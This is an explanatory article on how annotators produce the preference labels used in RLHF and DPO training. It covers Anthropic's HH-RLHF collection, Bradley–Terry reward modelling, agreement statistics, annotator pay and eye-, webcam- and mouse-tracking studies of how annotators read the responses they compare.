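# How people form the preference labels used to train AI models

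## What is a preference label and how is it collected?

A preference label records which of two or more responses a person judged to be better. Developers of AI models collect these labels in large numbers. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two responses written by a language model, then marks one as better. The developers use these labels to adjust the model so that it writes more responses of the kind annotators picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

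*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The method uses comparisons because nobody has managed to write down a formula that scores how good a chatbot's answer is. Lambert points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. How well comparisons substitute for the missing formula depends on the steps between the prompt and the person's choice.

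### From prompt to stored row

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one item, a person asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response is a single-sentence question about whether a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix would work. The other mentions that people have put mayonnaise and mustard into patties, adds that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and offers more recipes.

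de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, gave this item to new annotators with the instruction to determine which response is more helpful. Helpfulness is here the evaluated property, meaning the quality the annotator has to judge. The annotator whose record they print chose the mayonnaise response.

It is hard to see why. Perhaps the annotator liked the longer answer, read the teriyaki sentence as a question rather than an answer, or found the weapon remark funny. The label doesn't show which, because a row of preference data has only three parts: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It doesn't record how long the annotator took, whether they hesitated, why they chose as they did, or whether they reached the end of both responses. De Langis and colleagues built an interface to capture some of this information, and they note that most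 datasets in the field contain only final labels.

Preference labels are also relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the one shown with it. A comparison between two wrong answers therefore still produces a valid row in the dataset.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the original collection. Annotators wrote their own messages, asking for help with any text-based task, and the model returned two responses. The annotator picked one and the conversation continued from there, typically for about four comparisons. The same person therefore made the request and judged the answers. Lambert considers it an open question whether this is a good idea, since people may reward a model for agreeing with what they have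 just written.

For the helpfulness data, annotators were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they were given a different task: they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the *more harmful* response. Early versions of this task asked for the least harmful response, and some annotators found it confusing to try to provoke harm while also choosing the response that avoided it.

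The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches. Annotators made 44,000 with an early model and 52,000 with a system that generated several candidate responses, most often sixteen, and selected among them using a first round of labels. They made the last 22,000 with a series of improved models, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week. The harmlessness data added about 44,000 comparisons, nearly all from the early model.

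Anthropic largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In its longer instructions, it gave worked examples, warned that the model invents websites and statistics, and asked annotators to check specific claims. But Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking in practice, and they saw that annotators often preferred responses with broken web links.

Annotators could express some doubt through an eight-button scale, which ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. They were instructed to click near the middle when the two seemed equally good or bad. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted each of the others as a win of equal weight for the preferred response, whether the preference was mild or strong.

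### How labels train a model

In the standard method the labels first train a reward model. This is a language model with a different output: it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If response A has score rA and response B has score rB, then

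P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the probability that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings use the same curve on a different scale, and one point of score in Anthropic's reward models corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

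Training processes the rows in batches. For each row, the reward model scores both responses, the formula turns the scores into a probability for the recorded winner, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise that probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the model gave the mayonnaise response a 73% chance and the annotator chose it, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen teriyaki, the penalty would be 1.31, and the adjustment would raise the teriyaki score relative to the mayonnaise score.

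Now suppose four annotators judged this pair and three chose mayonnaise. The best-fitting difference is then the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which gives 75%. The formula gives the same result whether those four judgments came from four people with firm but opposed tastes or from one person who wavered over four sittings.

Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their dataset at this stage and another 369,000 written by a language model. No annotator judged these responses. A label on beef patties therefore has some influence, through the reward model, on answers to questions its annotator never saw.

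Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same rows without a separate reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the language model as a reference. They then train the working model on each row to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the copy. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a response's score becomes a constant times the logarithm of the working model's probability for that response divided by the copy's. Lambert lists the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 among the models trained with DPO. Because DPO uses the same labels, what annotators do or fail to do before clicking matters as much as it does with a reward model.

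### What this use of labels assumes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, spell out what developers take for granted when they train on such rows:

1. The annotator has a preference about the responses.
2. The task validly captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, pooling their answers recovers the truth.

For the beef patties, this means that the annotator found one answer more helpful, that "helpful" meant roughly the same to them as to Anthropic, and that their individual quirks would average out across annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues think that a preference can exist, and the task can capture it, to varying degrees. They expect these assumptions to hold well enough when annotators share an understanding of the property, hold views that persist, and use an interface that does not distort their choices. Many comparisons with an obvious difference in quality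 probably meet these conditions. Their doubts concern value-laden or ambiguous cases, and the later discussion of whether a stable preference lies behind the label covers the evidence.

HH-RLHF relies heavily on pooling annotators' judgments. Bai and colleagues left the definitions to the annotators and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of strict checking. But only one annotator labeled each pair, so no label came from a majority vote, and any pooling happened inside the reward model, across different pairs. The data also came mostly from a small group. When Anthropic first looked at who was doing the work, roughly twenty people accounted for about 80% of the data.

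### Agreement

The usual check on labels is agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. A raw percentage makes labels look more reliable than they are, since two people who choose between two responses by flipping coins will agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

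Suppose two annotators each judge ten pairs by clicking "left" or "right", and they agree on six pairs. The observed disagreement is 0.4. If ten of their twenty clicks were left and ten were right, two clicks drawn at random from the twenty would differ with probability 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.53, or about 0.24, which means their agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

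Real preference labels are close to this example. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time on about 320 HH-RLHF comparisons. People often miscite this figure as agreement among the annotators. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with earlier projects, and suspected that their sample was unusually hard. de Langis and colleagues later had three new annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness data. Agreement among the new annotators had an alpha of 0.25, and the new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time.

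Low agreement between annotators is hard to interpret, because carelessness, hard items and differences of taste all lower it. Anthropic ran into this problem when it had annotators review each other's conversations. Those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses became harder to choose between as the conversation improved. The company selected annotators by spot-checking their writing, and never by their judgements, guessing that good writers who held interesting conversations would also judge well. High agreement doesn't show that the judgements are right either, because annotators can all make the same mistake, such as trusting a dead link.

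### Who annotates, and on what terms

Anthropic hired freelancers on Upwork and US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About thirty regulars received the priority work. Bai and colleagues aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, but Upwork freelancers earned by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers by the task. Among the regulars, the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that paying them by the task encouraged quicker conversations. Pay per task works as a soft time limit because every minute of careful reading lowers the worker's hourly wage. The same is true in academic work, where De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which averaged 300 to 350 words of reading each.

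Larger developers mostly buy labels from specialist vendors. Buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases. In Lambert's example, a small contract of about $500,000, the labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more labels from the early batches than from the later ones. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on an investigation by the Guardian, the contractor GlobalLogic hired thousands of US raters for Google at $16 to $21 an hour. Google replied that such ratings measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic assigns workers to support engineers on projects that include Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Neither account makes clear how much of this work consists of comparing two responses.

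Some annotators are unpaid. The French government runs a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the one they prefer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the models. These volunteers have no financial reason to hurry, but they also receive no training or detailed instructions.

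It is unclear how much preference data still comes from people. Anthropic was already replacing some human labels in 2022. For *Constitutional AI*, it kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model label harmlessness using written principles. Others have also moved toward AI labels because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI-generated one costs less than a cent. At those rates, labeling a dataset as large as HH-RLHF would cost at least $160,000 with people and under $1,700 with AI.

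According to Lambert in *Lecture 7*, AI feedback has since become the default, yet leading companies still use human preference data and regard it as an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Nvidia, for example, combines AI feedback with human preferences from the vendor Scale AI. Some research supports having people label the hard comparisons and a model label the rest. The proportions of human and AI labels used for the latest models are not public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

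## How can an annotator's attention be recorded?

A row of preference data leaves out what the annotator did before choosing, so researchers record this as process data. They can track the annotator's eyes with a laboratory eye tracker or a webcam, make the annotator uncover the text with a mouse, or log scrolling, clicks and time. All of these methods record positions and times, and researchers have to infer attention from them.

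### Laboratory eye tracking

Readers have to move their eyes because only the centre of the visual field is sharp. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, put the sharpest region at about one degree of visual angle around the point of gaze. The eyes jump along a line of text, pausing between jumps. The pauses, called fixations, usually last 150 to 500 milliseconds (ms) and average 200 to 250 ms. The jumps, called saccades, cover 7 to 9 letters in English and take 20 to 35 ms. Readers take in almost nothing during a saccade.

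An eye tracker shines infrared light on the eye and films it. In the image, the pupil appears dark and the cornea reflects a bright spot. The pupil moves in the image when the eye turns, and the researcher must calibrate the tracker to match that movement to places on the screen. The annotator looks at dots in known places, and the software works out which eye position goes with each one. A second round of dots, called validation, measures the remaining error. Schotter and Dillon prefer an error smaller than one character, since neighbouring words are only a space apart. Because people slouch, they also recommend frequent checks during the session.

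Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used this method on preference judgements. Their 24 participants read a prompt, then one response, then the other, and picked the better one. The tracker took 60 readings a second. That gives about fifteen readings in a typical fixation, which is enough to find the pauses, but only one or two in a saccade, which is coarse for studying the jumps. Many reading laboratories use trackers that take 1,000 readings a second.

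An eye tracker outputs a list of times and screen coordinates, which researchers then have to match to words. Hienert and Krämer (2026), in *EyeLiveMetrics*, point out that most eye-tracking software stores the coordinates and the screen images without linking them, and offer a browser plugin that does the matching in real time. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran character recognition on screenshots to draw a box around each word, then assigned each fixation to the nearest box.

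The nearest box can be on the wrong line because of vertical drift, a gradual slip of the recorded gaze above or below the line the person is reading. If lines are 64 pixels apart, a vertical error of more than 32 pixels assigns a look at "weapon" to a word on the line above or below. Kaltenberger, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sure About That Line?*, tested the rule of choosing the closest line against recordings that people had corrected by hand. The rule was right for a median of 93.5% of fixations in one laboratory dataset and 86.7% in another. After the researchers degraded the first dataset to resemble webcam recordings, accuracy fell to 67.4%. Their own method also uses readers' tendency to stay on a line or move to the next. It raised the three figures to 97.8%, 91.5% and 78.5% when it processed ten fixations at a time.

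Corrections of this kind rely on assumptions about how people read. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues treated a fixation as drift if it landed further to the right than the previous fixation but on a different line, and moved it back to the previous fixation's line. This makes sense for someone who reads line by line, but it also erases real jumps down and to the right, which an annotator might make when skimming or looking for a fact.

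### The measures

Studies of annotators mostly rely on six measures:

- **First fixation duration** is the length of the first fixation on a word.
- **Total reading time** is the sum of all fixations on a word. With a mouse, the equivalent is dwell time.
- **Number of fixations** is how many times the eyes paused on a word.
- **Backward eye movements**, or regressions, are saccades to earlier text.
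- **Word coverage** is the share of words that the annotator looked or pointed at for longer than a set minimum.
- **Path between sections** is the order in which the annotator visited the prompt and the two responses.

If an annotator's eyes rest on "mayonnaise" for 240 ms, move on, and come back for 310 ms, the first fixation duration is 240 ms, the total reading time is 550 ms, and the number of fixations is two. To trace the annotator's path, de Langis and colleagues count a section as read once the annotator has spent at least a second there. Someone who goes from the prompt to response A, then to B, then back to A has a path of length three and has re-read A.

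Measurements based on these definitions depend on how the software finds fixations and saccades. Schotter and Dillon report that 10 to 15% of saccades in ordinary reading go back to an earlier word. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 48 backward saccades out of 109 per text, or 44%, for 38 students who read and compared short responses. Perhaps people go back more when they have to judge a text, or when they read in a second language, as many of these students probably did. The difference may also come from the method of counting, since He and colleagues detected saccades by looking for unusually fast movements in recordings made at 60 samples a second. Counts of backward saccades from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare.

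Researchers also discard fixations that seem too short or too long to reflect reading. Schotter and Dillon cite a survey of 185 articles in which the most common minimum was 80 ms and the maximum, if any, ranged from 500 to 3,000 ms. The survey found no published rationale for the 80 ms minimum.

### Webcams

A webcam can track eyes outside the laboratory, but much less precisely. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a website where crowd workers asked language models about topics of their choice and rated or compared the answers. A program called WebGazer estimated where each worker was looking. It uses a regression model that it fits to the webcam images during calibration, while the worker keeps their head inside a green box on the screen.

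The site recorded the gaze position about every 0.1 seconds. At that rate, a typical fixation produces two or three records, and most saccades fall between records. Chang and colleagues used large type and wide line spacing, but such data can still show only roughly which part of a response someone looked at, and are of little use for measuring first fixation durations. De Langis and colleagues decided against webcams for their study because of the low frame rate and unreliable calibration.

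Webcam studies also lose participants. Chang and colleagues required a calibration accuracy of only 70%, a compromise between data quality and quantity. Of 83 workers, 39 still fell below the thresholds for how much of their gaze landed on the responses or how many characters they viewed. These workers might have had bad cameras or might not have been reading. The researchers checked workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or non-committal. This probably improves the data for training a model, but it also discards some of the careless reading that someone studying annotators would want to see.

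### Mouse tracking over blurred text

In mouse tracking for reading, the screen shows blurred text with a small clear region around the pointer, and the annotator moves the pointer to read. The method needs no calibration and has no vertical drift, because the browser can detect which character is under the pointer. De Langis and colleagues used this method to record 300 annotators and turned their pointer movements into a score for each word.

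Suppose a response contains the words "people put mayonnaise in beef patties". As the annotator moves the pointer across "mayonnaise", the interface records the short time the pointer is over each of the ten letters.

1. **Sum the characters.** The ten stays add up to one visit of 520 ms. Later the pointer brushes the word for 90 ms, and later still it returns for 300 ms.
2. **Drop implausible visits.** The procedure discards anything outside 160 to 4,000 ms, so the 90 ms visit goes. The other two give a dwell time of 820 ms.
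3. **Standardise.** In this example, the words with any remaining dwell time average 380 ms, with a standard deviation of 227. The standardised value, or z-score, for "mayonnaise" is (820 − 380) / 227 = 1.94.
4. **Sort into bins.** A word with no remaining dwell time scores 0. The others score 1 for a z-score below −1, 2 from −1 to −0.5, 3 from −0.5 to 0.5, 4 from 0.5 to 1, and 5 from 1 upwards.

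| Word | Visits (ms) | Dwell time (ms) | z-score | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 300 | 300 | −0.35 | 3 |
| put | 200 | 200 | −0.79 | 2 |
| mayonnaise | 520, 90, 300 | 820 | 1.94 | 5 |
| in | 70 | none | none | 0 |
| beef | 220 | 220 | −0.70 | 2 |
| patties | 360, 5,000 | 360 | −0.09 | 3 |

Word coverage here is five out of six, or 83%. De Langis and colleagues then average the scores of the annotators who read the same item.

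The annotator almost certainly read "in", but it scores 0. Short words are easier to miss because a pointer moving at a steady 40 ms per character spends 400 ms on "mayonnaise" but only 80 ms on "in", which is below the minimum. De Langis and colleagues therefore expect coverage well below 100% even from careful readers. The five-second stop on "patties" also disappears. The annotator may have been distracted, or deciding between the two responses with the pointer at rest.

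Because the scores are standardised, an annotator who spent exactly twice as long as another on every word would get the same z-scores, as long as no visit crossed a cut-off. The word scores therefore show how one person spread their attention within a trial. The raw times and the coverage are needed to tell whether that person read carefully or rushed.

The cut-offs are a convention. DiLi Lab, a research group that maintains a light version of the method, uses 160 and 4,000 ms by default in its public code, but lets researchers set their own limits and advises them to check the sampling rate first.

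### Does the pointer follow the eye?

The main validation comes from Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*. They collected mouse data for English texts that already had eye-tracking data. They also collected self-paced reading data, in which readers press a key to move on to the next piece of text. The word-by-word mouse times correlated well with the eye-tracking times, and better than the self-paced times did. Like eye-tracking times, mouse times also rose linearly with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context. In a second experiment, the method detected English readers' known tendency to attach an ambiguous phrase to the nearer of two possible words.

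This is good evidence that the same words slow people down under both methods. But the eye-tracking data came from different readers, so the comparison can't show that one person's pointer follows that person's eyes from moment to moment. Wilcox and colleagues also found that people mix two strategies. They sometimes stop the pointer on individual words, much as the eyes do, and sometimes sweep it more evenly over the text, slowing down where it gets difficult. The experiments also didn't involve choosing between two responses.

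Blurred text probably slows reading, because readers normally pick up some information about the next words before they look at them directly, and the blur takes much of that away. Schotter and Dillon note that a similar eye-tracking technique, which shows only the text around the point of gaze, can disrupt reading when the window is small. In *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*, Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking to test how hiding half of every word affects reading. They measured first-pass reveal time, the time a person spends uncovering a word on the first pass through the text. English readers needed about 70 ms more per word with only the top half visible than with whole words, and another 90 ms on top of that with only the bottom half visible.

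But Ding and colleagues had blur in every condition, so these figures measure the effect of damaged words, not of the blur. All of de Langis and colleagues' annotators read through the blur too, so there is no group with clear text to compare them with. The blur might affect comparing answers more than reading them. An annotator who would normally glance across at the teriyaki answer has to move the mouse there to uncover it again, and may not bother.

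### Scrolling, clicks and time

An ordinary website can log scrolling, clicks, pointer position and time without blurring anything. A researcher can use the log to work out how far down a response the annotator scrolled and how long they took to choose. Some researchers treat this time as a sign of doubt.

Mouse position doesn't always show where a person is looking. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse and gaze position together, on clear text, and found only a weak correlation for short responses. The correlation was strong for medium and long responses, because people had to move the mouse to the text box to scroll. Errors in the webcam data may account for part of the weak result, but people also have little reason to move the mouse while reading two sentences. The mouse data was still useful. When Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict preferences from these records, leaving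 out the mouse data worsened its predictions more than leaving out the gaze data.

Total time is a flawed measure of attention because it includes any time the annotator spent doing something else, and it partly reflects the rules of the task. Chang and colleagues asked workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so a total of 95 seconds in their study is poor evidence of interest.

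### Predicting gaze from the text

Since recording gaze is expensive, some researchers generate it instead. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried an existing language model trained on recorded eye movements. For each word in a text, the model predicts measures such as first fixation duration and total reading time. These predictions are called synthetic gaze.

The synthetic gaze data only partly matched the real recordings. Participants spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones, a difference in total reading time of 0.20 standard deviations. In the synthetic data, the difference was 0.12. Where all three participants in a group had agreed, the real difference was 0.26, while the synthetic one was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that training on gaze from preference tasks would help.

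The model received each response on its own, so its prediction is the same whoever the annotator is and whatever the other response says. Even with more training data, it could estimate which words tend to slow readers down, but not whether a particular annotator read to the end.

### Does looking mean thinking?

All of these methods depend on the eye–mind link, the assumption that where people look reflects what they are processing. It is well supported by evidence that meaning affects eye movements. Schotter and Dillon review experiments in which readers fixate longer on words that are rare, ambiguous or hard to predict. Readers also slow down at a sentence about inflating a carrot with a pump, but much less, or not at all, if the text before it has set up a cartoon-like world.

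Eye movements are only a loose guide to what a reader takes in, though. Readers skip about 30% of words, and "the" about half the time, yet they process a skipped word to some extent while looking at the one before it. It is unclear how deeply they process it. They skip predictable words more often, which suggests that they have grasped the meaning, but they sometimes also skip short words that make no sense in the sentence. A missing fixation on "not" is therefore weak evidence that an annotator missed the negation. A whole paragraph without fixations is much stronger evidence that the annotator didn't read it, because readers can preview only a little text past the point of gaze. People can also look at text without taking much in. When readers zone out, their eyes keep moving, but how long they look at a word depends less on how common it is.

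A long look is even harder to interpret. The annotator who chose the mayonnaise response looked for a long time at the remark about its use as a weapon, and could have been amused, confused or doubtful. Chang and colleagues based their measures on the idea that people spend more time on responses they like, whereas He and colleagues predicted that longer fixation time would go with lower ratings, because it signals effort. Both interpretations are plausible, and viewing time alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Backward eye movements are no easier to interpret. According to Schotter and Dillon, readers may go back because their eyes overshot, because they misread something, to gain time to think, or to fix the text in memory.

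Even well-established effects can be weak in this kind of data. He et al. found a correlation of 0.072 between how unexpected a word was and how long participants fixated on it, which was statistically significant but accounted for about half a percent of the variation in fixation time.

Other evidence can help narrow down what a recording of attention means. Ding and colleagues asked comprehension questions, Chang and colleagues asked for summaries, and de Langis and colleagues had annotators explain each choice by picking a reason from a list. But such checks can change the behaviour they are meant to explain. Schotter and Dillon cite studies in which harder comprehension questions made people re-read more.

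The choice of instrument is mostly a trade between precision and the number of annotators a study can reach:

| Instrument | Precision | Cost | Naturalness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory eye tracker | Single words, if calibration holds and the drift correction works | High: special equipment and visits to a laboratory | Clear text, but participants must keep fairly still | 24 participants (Lopez-Cardona and colleagues); 38 (He and colleagues) |
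| Webcam | Rough area of a response | Low for equipment, but calibration takes time and some data are unusable | Clear text in large type; head in a set position | 59 workers and 1,336 conversations after exclusions (Chang and colleagues) |
| Mouse over blurred text | Single words, with the pointer standing in for the eye | Low: a browser and a few dollars per annotator | Annotators can skip and go back, but can't glance | 300 annotators and 3,000 judgements (de Langis and colleagues) |
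| Scrolling, clicks and time | Part of the page at best | Very low | Annotators work as usual | Potentially every annotator on a platform |

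## Which parts of the responses do annotators read?

Annotators usually read the beginning of both responses, skip more words towards the end, and often go back to the response they choose. The evidence comes mainly from four published datasets, each from a different group, that record how people read while judging text from language models.

| Dataset | Annotators | Material | Response length | Display |
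|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferRead (de Langis and colleagues) | 300 native English speakers | 1,000 pairs, three annotators each | 130 to 142 words on average | Side by side, blurred |
| IFLLM (Chang and colleagues) | 59 crowd workers | 695 comparisons and 641 tasks with a single response | Short to very long, some with scrolling | Side by side for comparisons |
| OASST-ETC (Lopez-Cardona and colleagues) | 24 people with at least a master's degree | 360 pairs, 30 per person | 58 words on average | One after the other |
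| GREAT (He and colleagues) | 38 students | 39 texts, 15 pairs per person | 65 words on average | One after the other, then both for the rating |

PreferRead's annotation task is the closest to the one that produced HH-RLHF. De Langis and colleagues randomly sampled pairs from the helpfulness data, excluded the longest 10%, and adapted Anthropic's instructions. They told annotators to read the dialogue and both responses carefully and to re-read whatever they wanted. The average item, including the prompt, was 356 words long.

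In IFLLM, four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the workers' own questions. Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks.

OASST-ETC and GREAT took their texts from datasets that already had preference labels. The OASST-ETC texts come from OpenAssistant Conversations, which volunteers wrote and ranked. For each prompt, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues picked the two responses that the volunteers had ranked furthest apart. The GREAT texts come from MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot answers. In both studies, participants couldn't glance from one response to the other while the tracker recorded their reading. They also had little reason to stop partway through 60 words, so the evidence on unfinished reading comes mainly from PreferRead and IFLLM.

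### Attention falls towards the end

The PreferRead annotators rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response and 15.6 words of the chosen one. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the rejected responses were slightly shorter.

De Langis and colleagues call this "cognitive economy". They suspect that annotators often recognise the weaker response partway through and then read less of it. For instance, an annotator who stopped reading the mayonnaise response at the remark about weapons would have missed the offer of more recipes in its last sentence.

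These counts are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define a skipped word. Average word coverage of the responses was 55%, so about 60 words per response fell below the minimum dwell time of 160 ms. That is roughly three times the number reported as skipped. Perhaps a word counted as skipped only if the pointer never touched it.

Annotators who stop reading are also hard to distinguish from those who speed up. If an annotator speeds up from 40 to 30 ms per character, a four-letter word gets 120 ms instead of 160 and counts as unread, even though they uncovered the whole word. People probably speed up once they know what a response is about, so some of the apparent skipping near the end could be faster reading. The position of the last word each annotator uncovered would be better evidence that they stopped, but de Langis and colleagues don't report it.

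The blur may encourage annotators to skip text. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 commented on the mouse tracking. Seven of these comments were negative, and the main complaint was that it slowed reading.

Coverage of 55% doesn't mean that annotators ignored nearly half the text, though. Even the OASST-ETC participants, who read short, clear text in a laboratory, fixated on only 49% of the words. Comparing parts of the same item is more informative. The PreferRead annotators covered slightly more of the prompt (59%) than of the responses. They may also read selectively within a prompt. In one item about egg yolks, the prompt included an earlier exchange, and the annotator spent longer on the person's questions than on the assistant's rambling reply.

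From the webcam data in IFLLM, Chang and colleagues also found that workers gave most of their attention to the early part of medium and long responses. Workers reached the end of short responses quickly and then reread them. This pattern would be expected if people give every answer a similar amount of time, since they would have time to reread a short answer but would run out of time on a long one. If so, an annotator could read one pair thoroughly but only part of the next because its answers were longer.

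A response's position on the screen also seems to affect where workers look. On the right-hand response, they looked most at the opening words. On the left-hand response, they looked most at the end of the first line and the start of the next few, and they moved through the text faster. A webcam error that differs between the two sides of the screen could produce a similar shift, so the evidence that workers looked mostly near the top is stronger than the evidence for exactly where they looked. Reading the two sides differently doesn't necessarily bias the label. In PreferRead, where each response appeared on the left or right at random, annotators showed no significant preference for either side.

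People vary widely around these averages. When Chang and colleagues grouped similar gaze paths, they found that some workers read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the response. The researchers don't report how common each pattern was, and poor webcam calibration could have made some workers look as if they barely read.

### Going back to the chosen response

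Once annotators have seen both responses, they often return to one of them. De Langis and colleagues found re-reading in 54% of trials. Annotators went back to the response they chose in 38.4% of trials, to the rejected response in 25.4%, and to the prompt in 26.1%. Returns to the prompt were therefore about as common as returns to the rejected response, although the paper's abstract describes them as rare.

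Of the annotators who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. That is plausible, but pointer movements are less clear evidence of this than eye movements would be, because the pointer may also cross a response on its way to where the annotator clicks. Counting only visits of at least a second should exclude most of these crossings. It is also possible that annotators were still undecided and the last reading settled their choice.

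Most annotators re-read in some of their ten trials, but few did so in all ten or in none. De Langis and colleagues found no relation between re-reading and how similar the two responses were in meaning, which they measured with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers that researchers can compare. This is weak evidence about whether people re-read more when the choice is hard, because two responses can have similar content and still differ clearly in quality.

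The average path between sections had a length of 2.47, which is shorter than the re-reading rates imply. Visiting each section once makes a path of length two, and the re-reading rates add up to about 0.9 returns per trial, so the average should be at least 2.9 if everyone visited all three sections. Annotators may have spent less than a second in one section, but this would have to happen in roughly four out of ten trials to explain the gap. It seems more likely that the two measures were calculated using slightly different rules.

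About 18% of annotators went back and forth between the two responses, which de Langis and colleagues call a loop. They define a loop as going back and forth at least once in their list of measures, but at least twice in their results. The 18% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often annotators compare the responses directly.

### Does the preferred response get more attention?

The four studies seem to disagree about whether people look longer at the response they prefer, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each research group measured and whose preference it used.

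| Study | Measure | Result for the preferred response | Who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Returns and skipped words | More returns, fewer skipped words | The annotator |
| Chang and colleagues | Viewing time and furthest point reached | Longer, further | The annotator |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Time per word | Shorter | Volunteers who ranked the original dataset |
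| He and colleagues | Time per pixel | Longer | People who labeled MT-Bench |
| He and colleagues | Total fixation time | Shorter | People who labeled MT-Bench |

When two responses differ in length, people can spend more total time on the longer one but more time per word on the shorter one. For example, a participant who reads a preferred response of 70 words at 0.50 seconds per word and a rejected one of 50 words at 0.56 seconds per word would spend 35 seconds on the preferred response and 28 on the rejected one. This is close to the situation in OASST-ETC, where the preferred responses were considerably longer. The finding that rejected responses get more time per word is therefore compatible with the finding in IFLLM that people spend more total time on responses they like.

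Annotators spent only slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that rejected responses had longer total reading times, by 0.20 standard deviations, longer first fixations, by 0.18, and more fixations per word, by 0.17. They suspect that word length plays a part, although the preferred responses had the longer words, which take longer to read and should have pushed the difference the other way.

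The length of the whole response is a more likely explanation. If a reader pauses for a few seconds near the end of each response to form an opinion, the pause adds more time per word when the response is short. Rejected responses could also be harder to follow, or contain odd claims that make people stop. The averages don't show which of these explanations is right.

A bigger problem is that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the original dataset's labels to decide which responses counted as "rejected" in this analysis. Their participants agreed with those labels in only 58% of trials, and in 42% in the group with the least agreement. So in about two trials out of five, the "rejected" response was the one the participant had just picked. The result describes how people read responses that earlier volunteers had ranked low. It is still unknown whether people read a response more slowly when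 they reject it themselves, although the researchers recorded the choices needed to check.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a slightly larger difference, 0.26, for a subset of 107 pairs that they call unanimous. This label seems to mean that three participants read the pair, not that all three made the same choice. Captions to some of the paper's charts describe the subset this way, and its size fits. Each participant judged 30 of 45 prompts, so if those prompts were picked at random, all three would have read the same prompt in about 8 × 45 × (2/3)³ ≈ 107 cases. The larger difference may therefore come from averaging three people's reading times, which reduces noise, and not from clearer preferences.

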